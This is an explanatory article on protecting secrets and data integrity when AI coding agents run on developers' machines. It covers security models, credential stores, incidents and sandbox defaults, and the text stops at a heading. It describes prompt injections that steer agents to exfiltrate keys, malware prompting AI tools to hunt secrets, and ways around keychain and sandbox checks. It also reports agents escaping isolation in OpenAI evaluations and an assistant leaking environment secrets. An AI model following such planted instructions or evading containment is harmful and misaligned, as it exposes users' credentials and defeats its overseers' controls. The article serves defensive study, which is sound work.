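# Integrity and confidentiality in containing AI agents on personal machines

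## Confidentiality, integrity and agents that run as their user

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell, file access and web requests, in a loop until it has finished a task. Developers run coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, on their own computers to edit source files, install packages and run tests. An agent runs as two pieces of software, a model and a harness. The model takes in and produces text, usually on its maker's servers. The harness is an ordinary program on the user's machine that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

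*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop step by step. The harness first builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, stored notes about the user, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, then sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the list and sends the list back. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit. Any file or web page the agent opens goes into the same list as the user's instructions, which causes many problems.

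The other source of trouble, which predates language models, is that operating systems determine what a program may do mostly by which user is running it. Each running program, or process, carries the identity of a user account, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that identity against a file's permissions whenever the process opens the file. Any process it starts inherits the same identity. So a developer who starts a harness from a terminal gives the harness, and every command it runs, the developer's rights. The kernel applies the same checks whether the agent or the developer's text editor opens a file.

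Having a harness ask before it acts is a weaker safeguard than making the action impossible. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before its file tools access anything outside the starting folder, but this boundary is only a prompt, and an approved shell command can still write wherever the user's account can. Restricting the command itself requires a sandbox, which limits what a process and its child processes can reach and is usually enforced by the operating system.

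### A failing test and three secrets

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in one project folder. The developer's home directory also contains, outside that folder, an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to remote servers, and a browser profile, which stores cookies and saved logins. The developer's shell holds a GitHub token in an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to each program it starts. The project depends on a third-party library, and someone has added a line to the library's README instructing any AI agent that reads it to send the contents of the SSH key to a web address.

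To fix the test, an agent needs the project folder, a compiler or interpreter, some libraries and perhaps a download. It doesn't need any of the three secrets, but if it runs as the developer, it can reach all of them.

### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

Sending the key away would breach confidentiality, which means protecting data from anyone not entitled to read or receive it. Wiping the home directory or hiding a back door in the project would breach integrity, which means protecting data and systems from unauthorised change. Textbooks usually add a third property, availability, which means data and machines stay usable when their owner needs them.

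Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, put the secrecy side into mathematics, and designers of military computers took up their model widely. Every file gets a secrecy level, and so does every process. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), gives a compact statement of the rules, of which two matter most here:

- **No read up.** A process may read a file only if secrecy(process) ≥ secrecy(file).
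- **No write down.** A process may write to a file only if secrecy(process) ≤ secrecy(file).

The ban on writing down is needed because even a discreet general may run a program that copies a secret plan into a public file. In the full model, a process that both reads and writes a file must be at exactly the file's level, a process may append to a more secret file without reading it, and certain "trusted subjects" are exempt from the ban on writing down.

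Kenneth Biba turned the rules upside down in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His motivating case was a database of interstate transport routes. Plenty of harmless programs consult it, so it cannot be very secret, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it. No single secrecy level expresses "everyone may read this and no one may change it". Biba therefore gave files and processes a separate integrity level, which for a file reflects the damage that sabotage of it would cause. His strict policy mirrors Bell and LaPadula's:

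- **No read down.** A process may read a file only if integrity(process) ≤ integrity(file).
- **No write up.** A process may write to a file only if integrity(process) ≥ integrity(file).

The ban on writing up stops direct sabotage, and the ban on reading down deals with indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program uses bad data or a rigged subroutine and then does the damage itself.

Two files and one process are enough to show how the models differ. In this example, the SSH key has high secrecy and high integrity, and the library's README has low secrecy and low integrity.

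| What the process does | Bell–LaPadula rules | Biba rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the key and appends it to the README | Forbid it | Allow it |
| Reads the README and appends its text to the key file | Allow it | Forbid it |

Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules forbid any process to copy the key into the README, because reading the key requires a high secrecy level and writing to the README requires a low one. Biba's rules allow this copying, since it moves trustworthy data into an untrustworthy file. In the other direction, Bell and LaPadula's rules allow a process of low secrecy to read the README and append its contents to the key file. This corrupts the key file but doesn't move a secret anywhere less secret. Biba's rules block it, because only a process of high integrity may write to the key file, and such a process may not read the README.

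A system can therefore keep every secret but let anyone tamper with its data, or the reverse, without breaking its own rules. McLean made a related point by replacing the ban on writing down with a rule that lets programs copy secrets into public files, and then proving the same "Basic Security Theorem" that supporters of the original model had cited in its favour. The theorem establishes only that a system stays secure if it starts secure and never takes an insecure step, so someone still has to decide what "secure" covers. Similarly, a correct proof that a sandbox blocks unauthorised writes does not show that the sandbox stops the SSH key from being read.

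If a single label covers both confidentiality and integrity, the two sets of rules conflict and information can no longer flow between levels, as Ray (2018) notes in lecture slides. Designers therefore give each item two independent labels.

Strict integrity would also stop the agent from working. An agent trusted to edit the project could not open the README, or almost any web page, because both are less trustworthy than the project. Biba's report also offers looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a process may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can no longer change anything above that level. The "ring" policy keeps levels fixed, lets a process read at any level and bans only writing upward. Many agent sandboxes resemble the ring policy. According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, for instance, sandboxed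 commands could write to the working folder and read the whole computer except certain denied directories. Biba acknowledged that this flexibility requires the program itself to check whatever it reads, which is hard for a language model reading a README.

Biba's policies concern trust, however, and a policy that allows all reading for the sake of usefulness gives up something on the secrecy side as well. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, observes that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, whereas it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Cutting off reads is thus sufficient to keep a given file from a given process, however badly the process behaves afterwards. (The GitHub token is an awkward case, since it arrives in the process's environment without the process opening any file.)

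### What the developer can repair

If the agent deletes the project folder, the developer can restore it from a backup. If an SSH key is stolen, the thief's copy works as well as the developer's, and no action on the developer's machine will erase it. The developer can only revoke the key, which means telling every server that accepts it to stop doing so. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define revoking as taking away previously authorised access. Revoking the key blocks its future use, but the thief keeps anything already downloaded. Some of the data in a browser profile, such as the history of pages visited, cannot be revoked at all.

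Revocation also depends on noticing the theft. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it, unlike one that does its job badly, which leaves evidence in its wrong outputs. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a detectable theft is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in easily but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner finds out. Copying a computer file does no such damage, and a clever intruder can undo the logical traces.

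The asymmetry has exceptions. Backups may not exist, or may be on a drive the agent can also wipe. A small malicious change to source code can go unnoticed for months and reach everyone who installs the program. According to MITRE's report, tampering with crucial information can sometimes matter more than disclosing it. One failure can also lead to the other. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that an agent without file restrictions could plant a back door in the system to gain network access, and that an agent without network restrictions could send out SSH keys. Still, on a personal machine with decent backups, a copied key is usually the worse loss, because the developer may learn of it late and revoking the key does not undo what has already happened.

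### Least privilege and confinement

The obvious remedy is to give the agent fewer permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or mistake. In the example, the agent would have access only to the project folder and the tools needed to build the project.

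The smallest set of permissions is harder to state for an agent than for most software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, contrasts agents with Android apps. An Android app does a fixed range of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent receives its job in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and the job changes as the work goes on. The failing test might depend on a settings file outside the project folder, which nobody could have listed beforehand.

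Even a perfect list cannot keep sensitive data from every program, because some programs need it to do their jobs. Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop such a program from passing its caller's data to anyone else. He imagined a customer giving private data to a service written by a stranger, and described how the service could leak it to its owner. The service could write the data to a file for the owner to collect later, send it in a message to another process, or hide it in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program watches the slowdown. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and the slowdown a "covert" one, meaning a channel that nobody designed to carry information.

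Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson thought that quite impractical. He proposed a more usable rule, that when a confined program calls another program the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. The sandbox for the developer's agent must therefore hold the shell command, the test runner it starts, and whatever the test runner starts. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them. Limiting capacity protects large databases better than credentials, because a private key takes up only a few hundred or a few thousand bytes and even a very slow leak is enough to expose it.

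### Error, injection and malicious code

An agent can do harm even when no attacker is involved. While debugging a failing test, it might print all the environment variables to check a setting. This would put the user's GitHub token into the message list, and perhaps into a log file that the agent then publishes with the project. A wrong path in a delete command could erase the home directory.

In prompt injection, an adversary plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same natural-language channel. It distinguishes direct injection, in input submitted straight to the model, from indirect injection, in emails, web pages, files or tool outputs that the agent comes across later. The line in the README is an indirect injection.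 *SPA* also describes an attack that contains no instructions, in which an attacker puts a bank account number into an invoice and the agent pays that account while following its user's plan exactly.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that resembles the developer's situation. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read API keys (credentials for online services) from a settings file, and then to run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Before `ping` can contact a named computer, it must look up the name in DNS, the internet's directory of names. This lookup carried the secrets to the attacker's server, much as an ordinary bill could carry hidden data in Lampson's example. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`.

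Malicious software can do harm without the model's help. The library's own code might read the SSH key as soon as the agent runs the test suite. The key would never enter the model's context, and the harness would receive only a routine command to run the tests. MITRE's 1977 report classed this as a Trojan horse attack. Attackers can now also deliver such code through agent "skills", add-on packages of instructions that can include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026, a few months after the release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with skills.

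A better-trained model would probably obey the README less often and mistype fewer paths, but it would do little to stop malicious code in the test suite from stealing data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or the model's own misaligned aims. This approach suits the developer's machine because a mistaken command, an instruction followed from a README and a rigged library all lead to some process trying to open a file or a network connection. The limits also have to hold against the agent itself. The same paper describes agents in internal OpenAI evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, that used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

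## Where secrets sit on a personal machine and how agents leak them

The developer in the earlier example had three secrets within the agent's reach. Most working machines hold many more, because each online service issues its own credential. Each tool stores its credentials wherever is convenient, and the table lists the main locations. In file paths, `~` stands for the user's home directory.

| Store | Usual place and form | What a thief gains |
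|---|---|---|
| SSH private keys | Text files in `~/.ssh`, with or without a passphrase | Logins to every server that accepts the key, and often the right to change code on GitHub |
| Cloud credential files | Plain text, such as `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud | Whatever the account permits, from reading stored data to renting servers at the owner's expense |
| `.env` files | Plain text inside a project folder | The project's database passwords and API keys |
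| Environment variables | The memory of each running process, often filled from a plain-text start-up file | Any token the developer has set there |
| Command-line tool logins | Plain text, such as `~/.npmrc`, or the system keychain | The developer's identity on services such as GitHub or npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages |
| System keychain | An encrypted database that opens when the user logs in | Application passwords, tokens and the keys to other stores |
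| Browser profile | Database files, usually with encrypted passwords and sometimes with encrypted cookies | Accounts the user is logged in to, and saved passwords for others |

### Protection from other users and from other programs

Most of the protections on these stores keep out other people's accounts. They do little against an agent, which runs under the developer's own.

A file's mode records which accounts may read, change or run it. OpenSSH, the standard SSH software, won't use a private key that other accounts can read, so developers restrict the key file to its owner. An agent running under the owner's account can still read it. A passphrase gives stronger protection because OpenSSH encrypts the key file with it, so a thief who copies the file has to guess the passphrase to use the key. Developers often leave the passphrase blank so that scripts can connect unattended.

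Usually, only file permissions protect cloud credential files. A long-term Amazon access key is stored in plain text and works until someone deactivates it. Many companies have moved their staff to temporary credentials, which expire after a few hours, but a thief can still do a lot of damage in that time.

A `.env` file is a list of names and values that a program loads when it starts. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) explains that real secrets end up in these files on development machines because smaller services often have no test mode, so developers who would ideally use only test credentials put the production key in the file. Experienced developers tell git, the standard tool for recording and sharing versions of code, to ignore `.env`. This keeps the file out of published code but does not stop a program from opening it directly. SSH keys and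 cloud credentials are stored outside the project folder, so an agent confined to that folder cannot read them, but it can still read the `.env` file inside it.

A process receives environment variables, such as the GitHub token, without opening any file. On Linux, it can usually also read the variables of the user's other processes through the `/proc` system directory.

Command-line tools differ in how they store credentials. npm keeps its token as plain text in `~/.npmrc`. GitHub's tool, `gh`, puts its token in the system keychain where it can, but `gh auth token` prints it. AI tools store credentials in additional places. According to Netwrix, a security company, the coding assistant Continue writes its API keys in plain text to a file in the home directory. Netwrix also cites Trend Micro's finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services, recommend storing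 credentials in plain text.

An agent can use a logged-in tool without seeing the token. For example, it can run `gh` and act on GitHub as the developer. McDaniel (2026) makes the general point in *AI Insider Threat* that an agent's official permissions cover only part of what it can do, because it can also use any key or open login it finds.

The keychain is the first store on the list that may distinguish between programs. On macOS, each keychain item has a list of programs that may read it, and the system asks the user before letting any other program in. But if a developer saved the item with Apple's `security` command, that command is on the list, and any process can run it to read the item. Windows programs can use the Data Protection API (DPAPI) to encrypt data with keys tied to the user's login. A thief who copies the encrypted file to another computer gets nothing useful, but a program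 running as the same user on the same computer can generally have Windows decrypt it. Similarly, once the user has logged in and unlocked a Linux desktop keychain, most programs in the session can request its contents.

Browsers build on these services. On Windows, Chrome relied on DPAPI alone until July 2024, when Google introduced app-bound encryption in version 127, starting with cookies. A helper service with system privileges now checks that the program asking for decryption is Chrome. Malware therefore needs higher privileges or has to inject code into Chrome. Within months, several families of password-stealing malware had found ways around the check. On macOS, Chrome keeps its encryption key in the keychain, so the system normally prompts the user when another program requests the key. Firefox stores cookies unencrypted. A stolen session cookie can be more useful to an attacker than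 a password, because a website issues it after the user has passed every login check, including any second factor.

macOS also has privacy prompts, which appear when an application first tries to open certain personal folders, such as Documents, Desktop and Downloads. They do not cover `~/.ssh` or `~/.aws`. Permission also goes to the application as a whole, so a developer who once let the terminal into Documents has let in every command run from it.

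The prompts can still alert the user. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the agent to fix some compilation errors. The agent looked through the project and then began searching the user's whole home folder. The user noticed only because macOS started showing prompts for access to personal folders. macOS would not have shown a prompt if the agent had gone straight to `~/.ssh`.

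### Leaks by accident

An agent can leak a secret while doing what its user asked. Suppose a developer asks it to connect the project to a payment service. The agent needs the name of the variable that holds the key, so it opens `.env`, where the name and the value are on the same line. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, says the real value is then in the model's context, and the agent may copy it into a configuration file, a test or a commit (a saved set of changes to the code) as if it were a placeholder. Even if the agent doesn't copy the key anywhere, the key leaves the machine at the next step, when the harness sends the message list to the model's maker.

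In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November on an AI coding assistant doing a routine code review. When it could not find its configuration file, it collected all the variables set on the computer and leaked secrets, including live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had also read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions. Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of lasting memory, which means a warning in one session may have no effect on the next.

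The report presents the leak as the assistant's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log of the commands it ran. But the behaviour is plausible, because programs commonly take their settings from environment variables when a file is missing, and on macOS or Linux the command `env` prints all of them. An engineer might also run `env` while debugging, though the output would normally stay on the engineer's screen.

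Sometimes the harness stores a secret even though the model has made no mistake. When Claude Code asks the user to approve a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that Claude Code then saves the approved command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file inside the project folder. If the command contained a database password, the file will too, and anyone who publishes the folder will expose it. A security specialist writing for ironPeak describes doing this and later finding database passwords and API keys in the project's git history.

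Two security companies have counted the results:

- **On npm.** Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, as TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports. Thirty-three of the files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials.
- **On GitHub.** Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories (shared project folders), according to Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*.

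Accounts of the GitHub figures differ in detail. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 in git history, shared settings and saved agent conversations, which adds up to less than Smith's total. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the figure for public copies of the file. Both accounts cover only what people published. Many more settings files on private machines presumably contain similar passwords, which any agent working in the project can read.

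Instruction files, in which developers write standing guidance for an agent, can also leak secrets. Radware's *The New .env* found Google API keys, payment-service keys and production database passwords in them. In two-thirds of the repositories where such a file leaked a credential, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation.

These counts are small next to the total number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Docker concludes that code written with an agent leaks about twice as often as code written without one. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple tool failure, since developers remain in control. The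 comparison also doesn't control for the type of project. People who use coding agents may be building more software that calls AI services, and so handling more keys. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year.

Other confidential data leaks by the same route as credentials. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations. It included billing records, which, unlike keys, cannot be revoked.

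### Leaks through planted instructions

An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can try to make it search for secrets. In the prompt injection described in the previous section, hidden text led Claude Code to read API keys and send them out inside a `ping` command.

Attackers can also plant settings in a project's files. A project can include a `.claude/settings.json` file that gives everyone working on it the same Claude Code configuration, and anyone who can commit to the project can edit that file. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes how researchers used these files to run their own commands on a developer's machine and steal API tokens. One method relied on hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. A hook runs without the model processing or approving it, so training the model to resist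 injected text would not have stopped this method.

Attackers can also plant a prompt in the agent software itself. In 2025 a hacker compromised the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant and added a prompt telling it to wipe users' files and disrupt their Amazon cloud systems. According to Fortune (2025), the altered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed available for two days. The hacker reportedly wanted to embarrass Amazon, not carry out the attack. The prompt targeted integrity, but the hacker could equally have told the assistant to search the home directory for secrets.

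### Malicious software and the Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. Nx had about six million installs a week, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025). The attackers had proposed a code change whose title contained shell commands, and an automated workflow that checked titles ran those commands with the project's permissions. The commands gave them a GitHub token, which they used to trigger the publishing workflow and steal its npm token. The malicious packages stayed up for four hours.

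Installing one of them was enough to start the theft, because npm lets a package run a script as soon as installation finishes. The script exited on Windows, as Docker notes, so the victims were on macOS and Linux. It worked in three steps:

1. It collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens directly.
2. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with the option that turns off approval prompts, and gave them a written request to list files likely to contain secrets.
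3. It encoded the results and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, using the victim's `gh` login.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, which analysed data from more than a thousand of the cases, reproduces the written requests. In an early one, the attackers told the AI tool to search the home directory, down to eight levels, for names such as `.env`, `id_rsa` (a common name for an SSH key) and various cryptocurrency wallets. They told it not to use `sudo`, the command for gaining administrator rights, which might have asked for a password and alerted the user. The tool was to write only the paths into a file, and the script carried out the remaining steps. The attackers rewrote the request during the attack. One version described the AI tool as an authorised penetration tester, someone hired to test security by attacking it.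 Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, about half of them still valid at the time. GitGuardian's summary treats each repository as one compromised system, but Wiz found that some users had several repositories after running the package more than once. Wiz put the number of users with publicly leaked secrets at over 1,700.

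#### How much the AI tools contributed

The malware's use of AI tools drew the most attention but produced little. Wiz found at least one of the tools on roughly half of the victims' machines, while GitGuardian's figure was 33%. GitGuardian reports that the malware tried to use the tools on 366 systems, but only 95 produced the file of paths that the attackers wanted. It suggests that the tools often refused.

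Wiz reports that Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions. Almost a quarter of Gemini's interactions failed because by default it could work only inside the project folder. Other attempts failed because of missing credit or faulty configuration, and many searches covered only Nx's own directory and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI step took data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files taken, compared with the more than 2,000 it reports for the whole attack.

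So ordinary code took most of the credentials by reading variables and tokens from predictable places, and a model that refused every suspicious request would have made little difference. The failure rates also date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would carry out a more carefully worded request. Gemini's restriction to the project folder is a more durable obstacle because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

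#### After the theft

From 28 August the attackers used the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 82,901 secrets. Many of those secrets had never been on the machines where someone installed Nx. In a later round, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

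Revocation was slow even though the theft was public. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz also contacted more than 50 large affected organisations, and the vast majority had not known about the attack.

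The malware also attacked integrity. It added a shutdown command to the file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so each new terminal tried to shut the computer down. Victims noticed quickly and could fix the problem by deleting the line.

Later malware has searched more widely. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud that looks for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.npmrc`. It was also built to persist through AI coding sessions.

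### A test of 17,022 agent skills

Published incidents show that each kind of leak happens, but not how common it is. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in skills. Skills are add-on packages for agents, and their scripts usually run on the user's own machine with the user's rights.

They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, on 12 February 2026. It contained 170,226 skills, and they drew a random sample of 17,022, or 10%. Then they narrowed the sample in stages:

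1. A keyword search for terms related to credentials excluded 8,343 skills. Closer analysis of the text and code of the rest left 3,156 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate with Claude Code, on default settings, inside an isolated container. The container held fake credentials in environment variables and configuration files, each with a unique marker so that the researchers could trace it. They recorded network traffic, file writes and printed output.
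3. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an attack planted in material it would read, such as a web page asking for the API key. A skill went forward if it showed signs of leaking in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run. This left 1,427.
4. Three researchers compared the behaviour of each remaining skill with its stated purpose. They judged 907 harmless, since a skill for a paid service has to send that service a key. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

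That makes 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues between them.

Debug logging was by far the most common fault. Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in vulnerable skills to it (73.5%, or 59% if issues in malicious skills are also counted). Developers print values to the screen while testing a script and forget to remove the print statements. In an agent, the printed values enter the model's context, where a later instruction can get the model to reveal them, whereas in an ordinary program they might do little harm. One skill for Google's office software printed both of the user's access tokens. Most of the other careless faults were credentials written directly into a skill's code (249 issues) and credentials passed in unsafe ways, such as in the text of a command (110).

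The results are also relevant to planted instructions. Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 237 leaked credentials under attack but in at most one of three ordinary runs. A developer trying out one of these skills would probably have seen nothing wrong. The paper claims that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, but only 283 met its own threshold for leaking in ordinary runs. The higher figure probably mixes ordinary runs with attacks.

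More than a third of the 83 malicious skills combined several methods of attack. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. Another, described as a system administration tool, stole the SSH private key, recorded keystrokes and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. SkillsMP removed all 83 after the researchers reported them. Deleting credentials from carelessly written skills was less effective, because more than 50 independent copies still contained credentials that the original developers had removed.

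Random sampling makes the 3.1% a good estimate for SkillsMP as a whole, with a margin of error under one percentage point by the authors' calculation. It could be too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and missed secrets that a script first copied into another variable, and the two-minute limit on each run would have hidden anything that took longer.

The 3.1% is a share of published skills, not of personal machines. The sample counts a skill that nobody installed the same as one with thousands of users, so the figure cannot show how many people have lost a credential or how likely a typical user is to install a leaky skill. The researchers also supplied the credentials, so their tests show what a skill does when a key is within reach. They do not show how many keys real machines hold, or whether a browser profile or an SSH key would have leaked under the same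 conditions.

Some leaks in the study were not thefts. In 394 of the affected skills, the secret appeared in printed output, and so in the model's context. In 68, it went to a server under an attacker's control. A key in the context has already gone to the model's maker and may be in a saved transcript, but someone still has to extract it before using it. Developers choosing what to restrict can learn more from how often ordinary, well-meant code printed a secret simply because it could read one.

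## What agent sandboxes restrict by default

Agent makers added sandboxes partly to reduce the number of approval prompts. Before the Cursor editor had a sandbox, its users listed commands that the agent could run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox's first version, explains that even seemingly harmless entries such as `find` gave the agent more power than intended. The `find` command searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each one. A sandbox limits what the running process can do, whichever command started it. The agent can then run most commands without approval, because the operating system blocks anything outside the limits.

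By default, these limits usually stop commands from writing outside the project folder but let them read almost any file the user can.

### How macOS confines a command

macOS has a built-in sandboxing system, Seatbelt, which Chrome and Apple's own applications also use. To confine a command, the harness writes a profile, which is a list of rules, and starts the command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program. Whenever the command tries to open a file or a network connection, the kernel checks the profile as well as the user's ordinary permissions. Any process that the command starts is under the same profile and cannot remove it.

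A simplified profile for the developer's project might look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/project"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/project/.git/hooks"))
```

The second line forbids everything that the later lines don't allow, including network access. The next two let the command start other programs and read any file. Of the last two, the first allows writing in the project folder and the second blocks it in one folder inside, since a later rule overrides an earlier one. The SSH key is outside the project, so the command can read it but not change it.

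Real profiles are longer because programs need various system services, some of which offer a way out of the sandbox. On macOS, for example, launchd and LaunchServices can start programs that don't inherit the sandbox. *Sandboxing*, the documentation for the Zed code editor's agent, says that sandboxed commands can reach only a short list of services that developer tools need. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. These measures guard against the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

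### How Linux confines a command

On Linux, agent makers combine up to three tools. The first is Bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in its own namespaces. A namespace is a private version of something that processes normally share, such as the network or the tree of folders. Bubblewrap can build a private folder tree by mounting parts of the real disk in it, each either read-only or writable. In simplified form, a harness might run the developer's tests like this:

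```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
      --ro-bind /home/dev/project/.git/hooks /home/dev/project/.git/hooks \
      --unshare-net \
      npm test
```

1. `--ro-bind / /` mounts the whole disk read-only.
2. `--bind` mounts the project folder again on top, this time writable.
3. The second `--ro-bind` makes the hooks folder inside the project read-only again.
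4. `--unshare-net` gives the command a private network with no connection to the real one.
5. `npm test` runs the tests under these limits.

If a test tries to change the SSH key, the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system", even though the developer's account owns the file. The test can still read the key, because a read-only mount blocks only changes. To hide the key, the harness would have to leave the home directory out of the tree or mount something over it.

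Mounts also can't easily protect a file that doesn't exist yet, since there is nothing to mount over. According to Anthropic, Claude Code works around this by creating an empty read-only file at each such path while a command runs. Zed warns that an agent with access to a folder that isn't yet a Git repository could create a `.git` folder there.

The second tool is Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel. Before the command runs, its process gives the kernel a list of folders and the access allowed in each. The process and its children then permanently lose all other file access of the kinds the policy covers. An equivalent of the policy above would allow reading under `/` and writing under the project folder. Landlock rules only grant access, so protecting one subfolder of a writable project is harder.

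The third, seccomp, filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A seccomp filter can check which call a program is making and any simple numbers passed with it, so it can stop the program from opening a network socket. It can't allow one file and block another, because the call passes the file name as a pointer, which the filter can't follow.

Products combine these tools differently, and the combinations change. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now describes Bubblewrap with seccomp as the default on Linux. Cursor uses Landlock and falls back on Bubblewrap. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same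 machine. Some of these sockets are as risky as the macOS services. For example, a command that can reach Docker's socket can make Docker start a container with access to the user's whole disk.

### Defaults in five products

The table gives the default settings on macOS and Linux. For products whose sandbox is off by default, the last three columns describe how the sandbox behaves once the user turns it on.

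| Product and date of documentation | Sandbox at start | Commands can write to | Commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Off | The working folder, folders the user has added and a temporary folder | Almost the whole computer | No domains at first; new ones need approval |
| Codex, August 2026 | On | The project and temporary folders, or nothing in read-only mode | Anywhere | Off |
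| Cursor, November 2026 | On for most shell commands | The project and temporary folders | Almost anywhere | Open to a built-in list of domains |
| Zed, undated | On | The project folders, except Git's own files, and a temporary folder | Most of the disk | Off until the user approves it |
| Gemini CLI on macOS, undated | Off | The project folder | Most of the disk | Open |

#### Claude Code

Claude Code doesn't sandbox commands until the user types `/sandbox` or changes a setting. If the sandbox is enabled but can't start because software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting makes it exit. On Windows, it runs commands unsandboxed unless the user runs it inside WSL2, which provides a Linux system.

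Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still read credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name `~/.ssh` and the GitHub token individually or turn on a broader block on reading.

#### Codex

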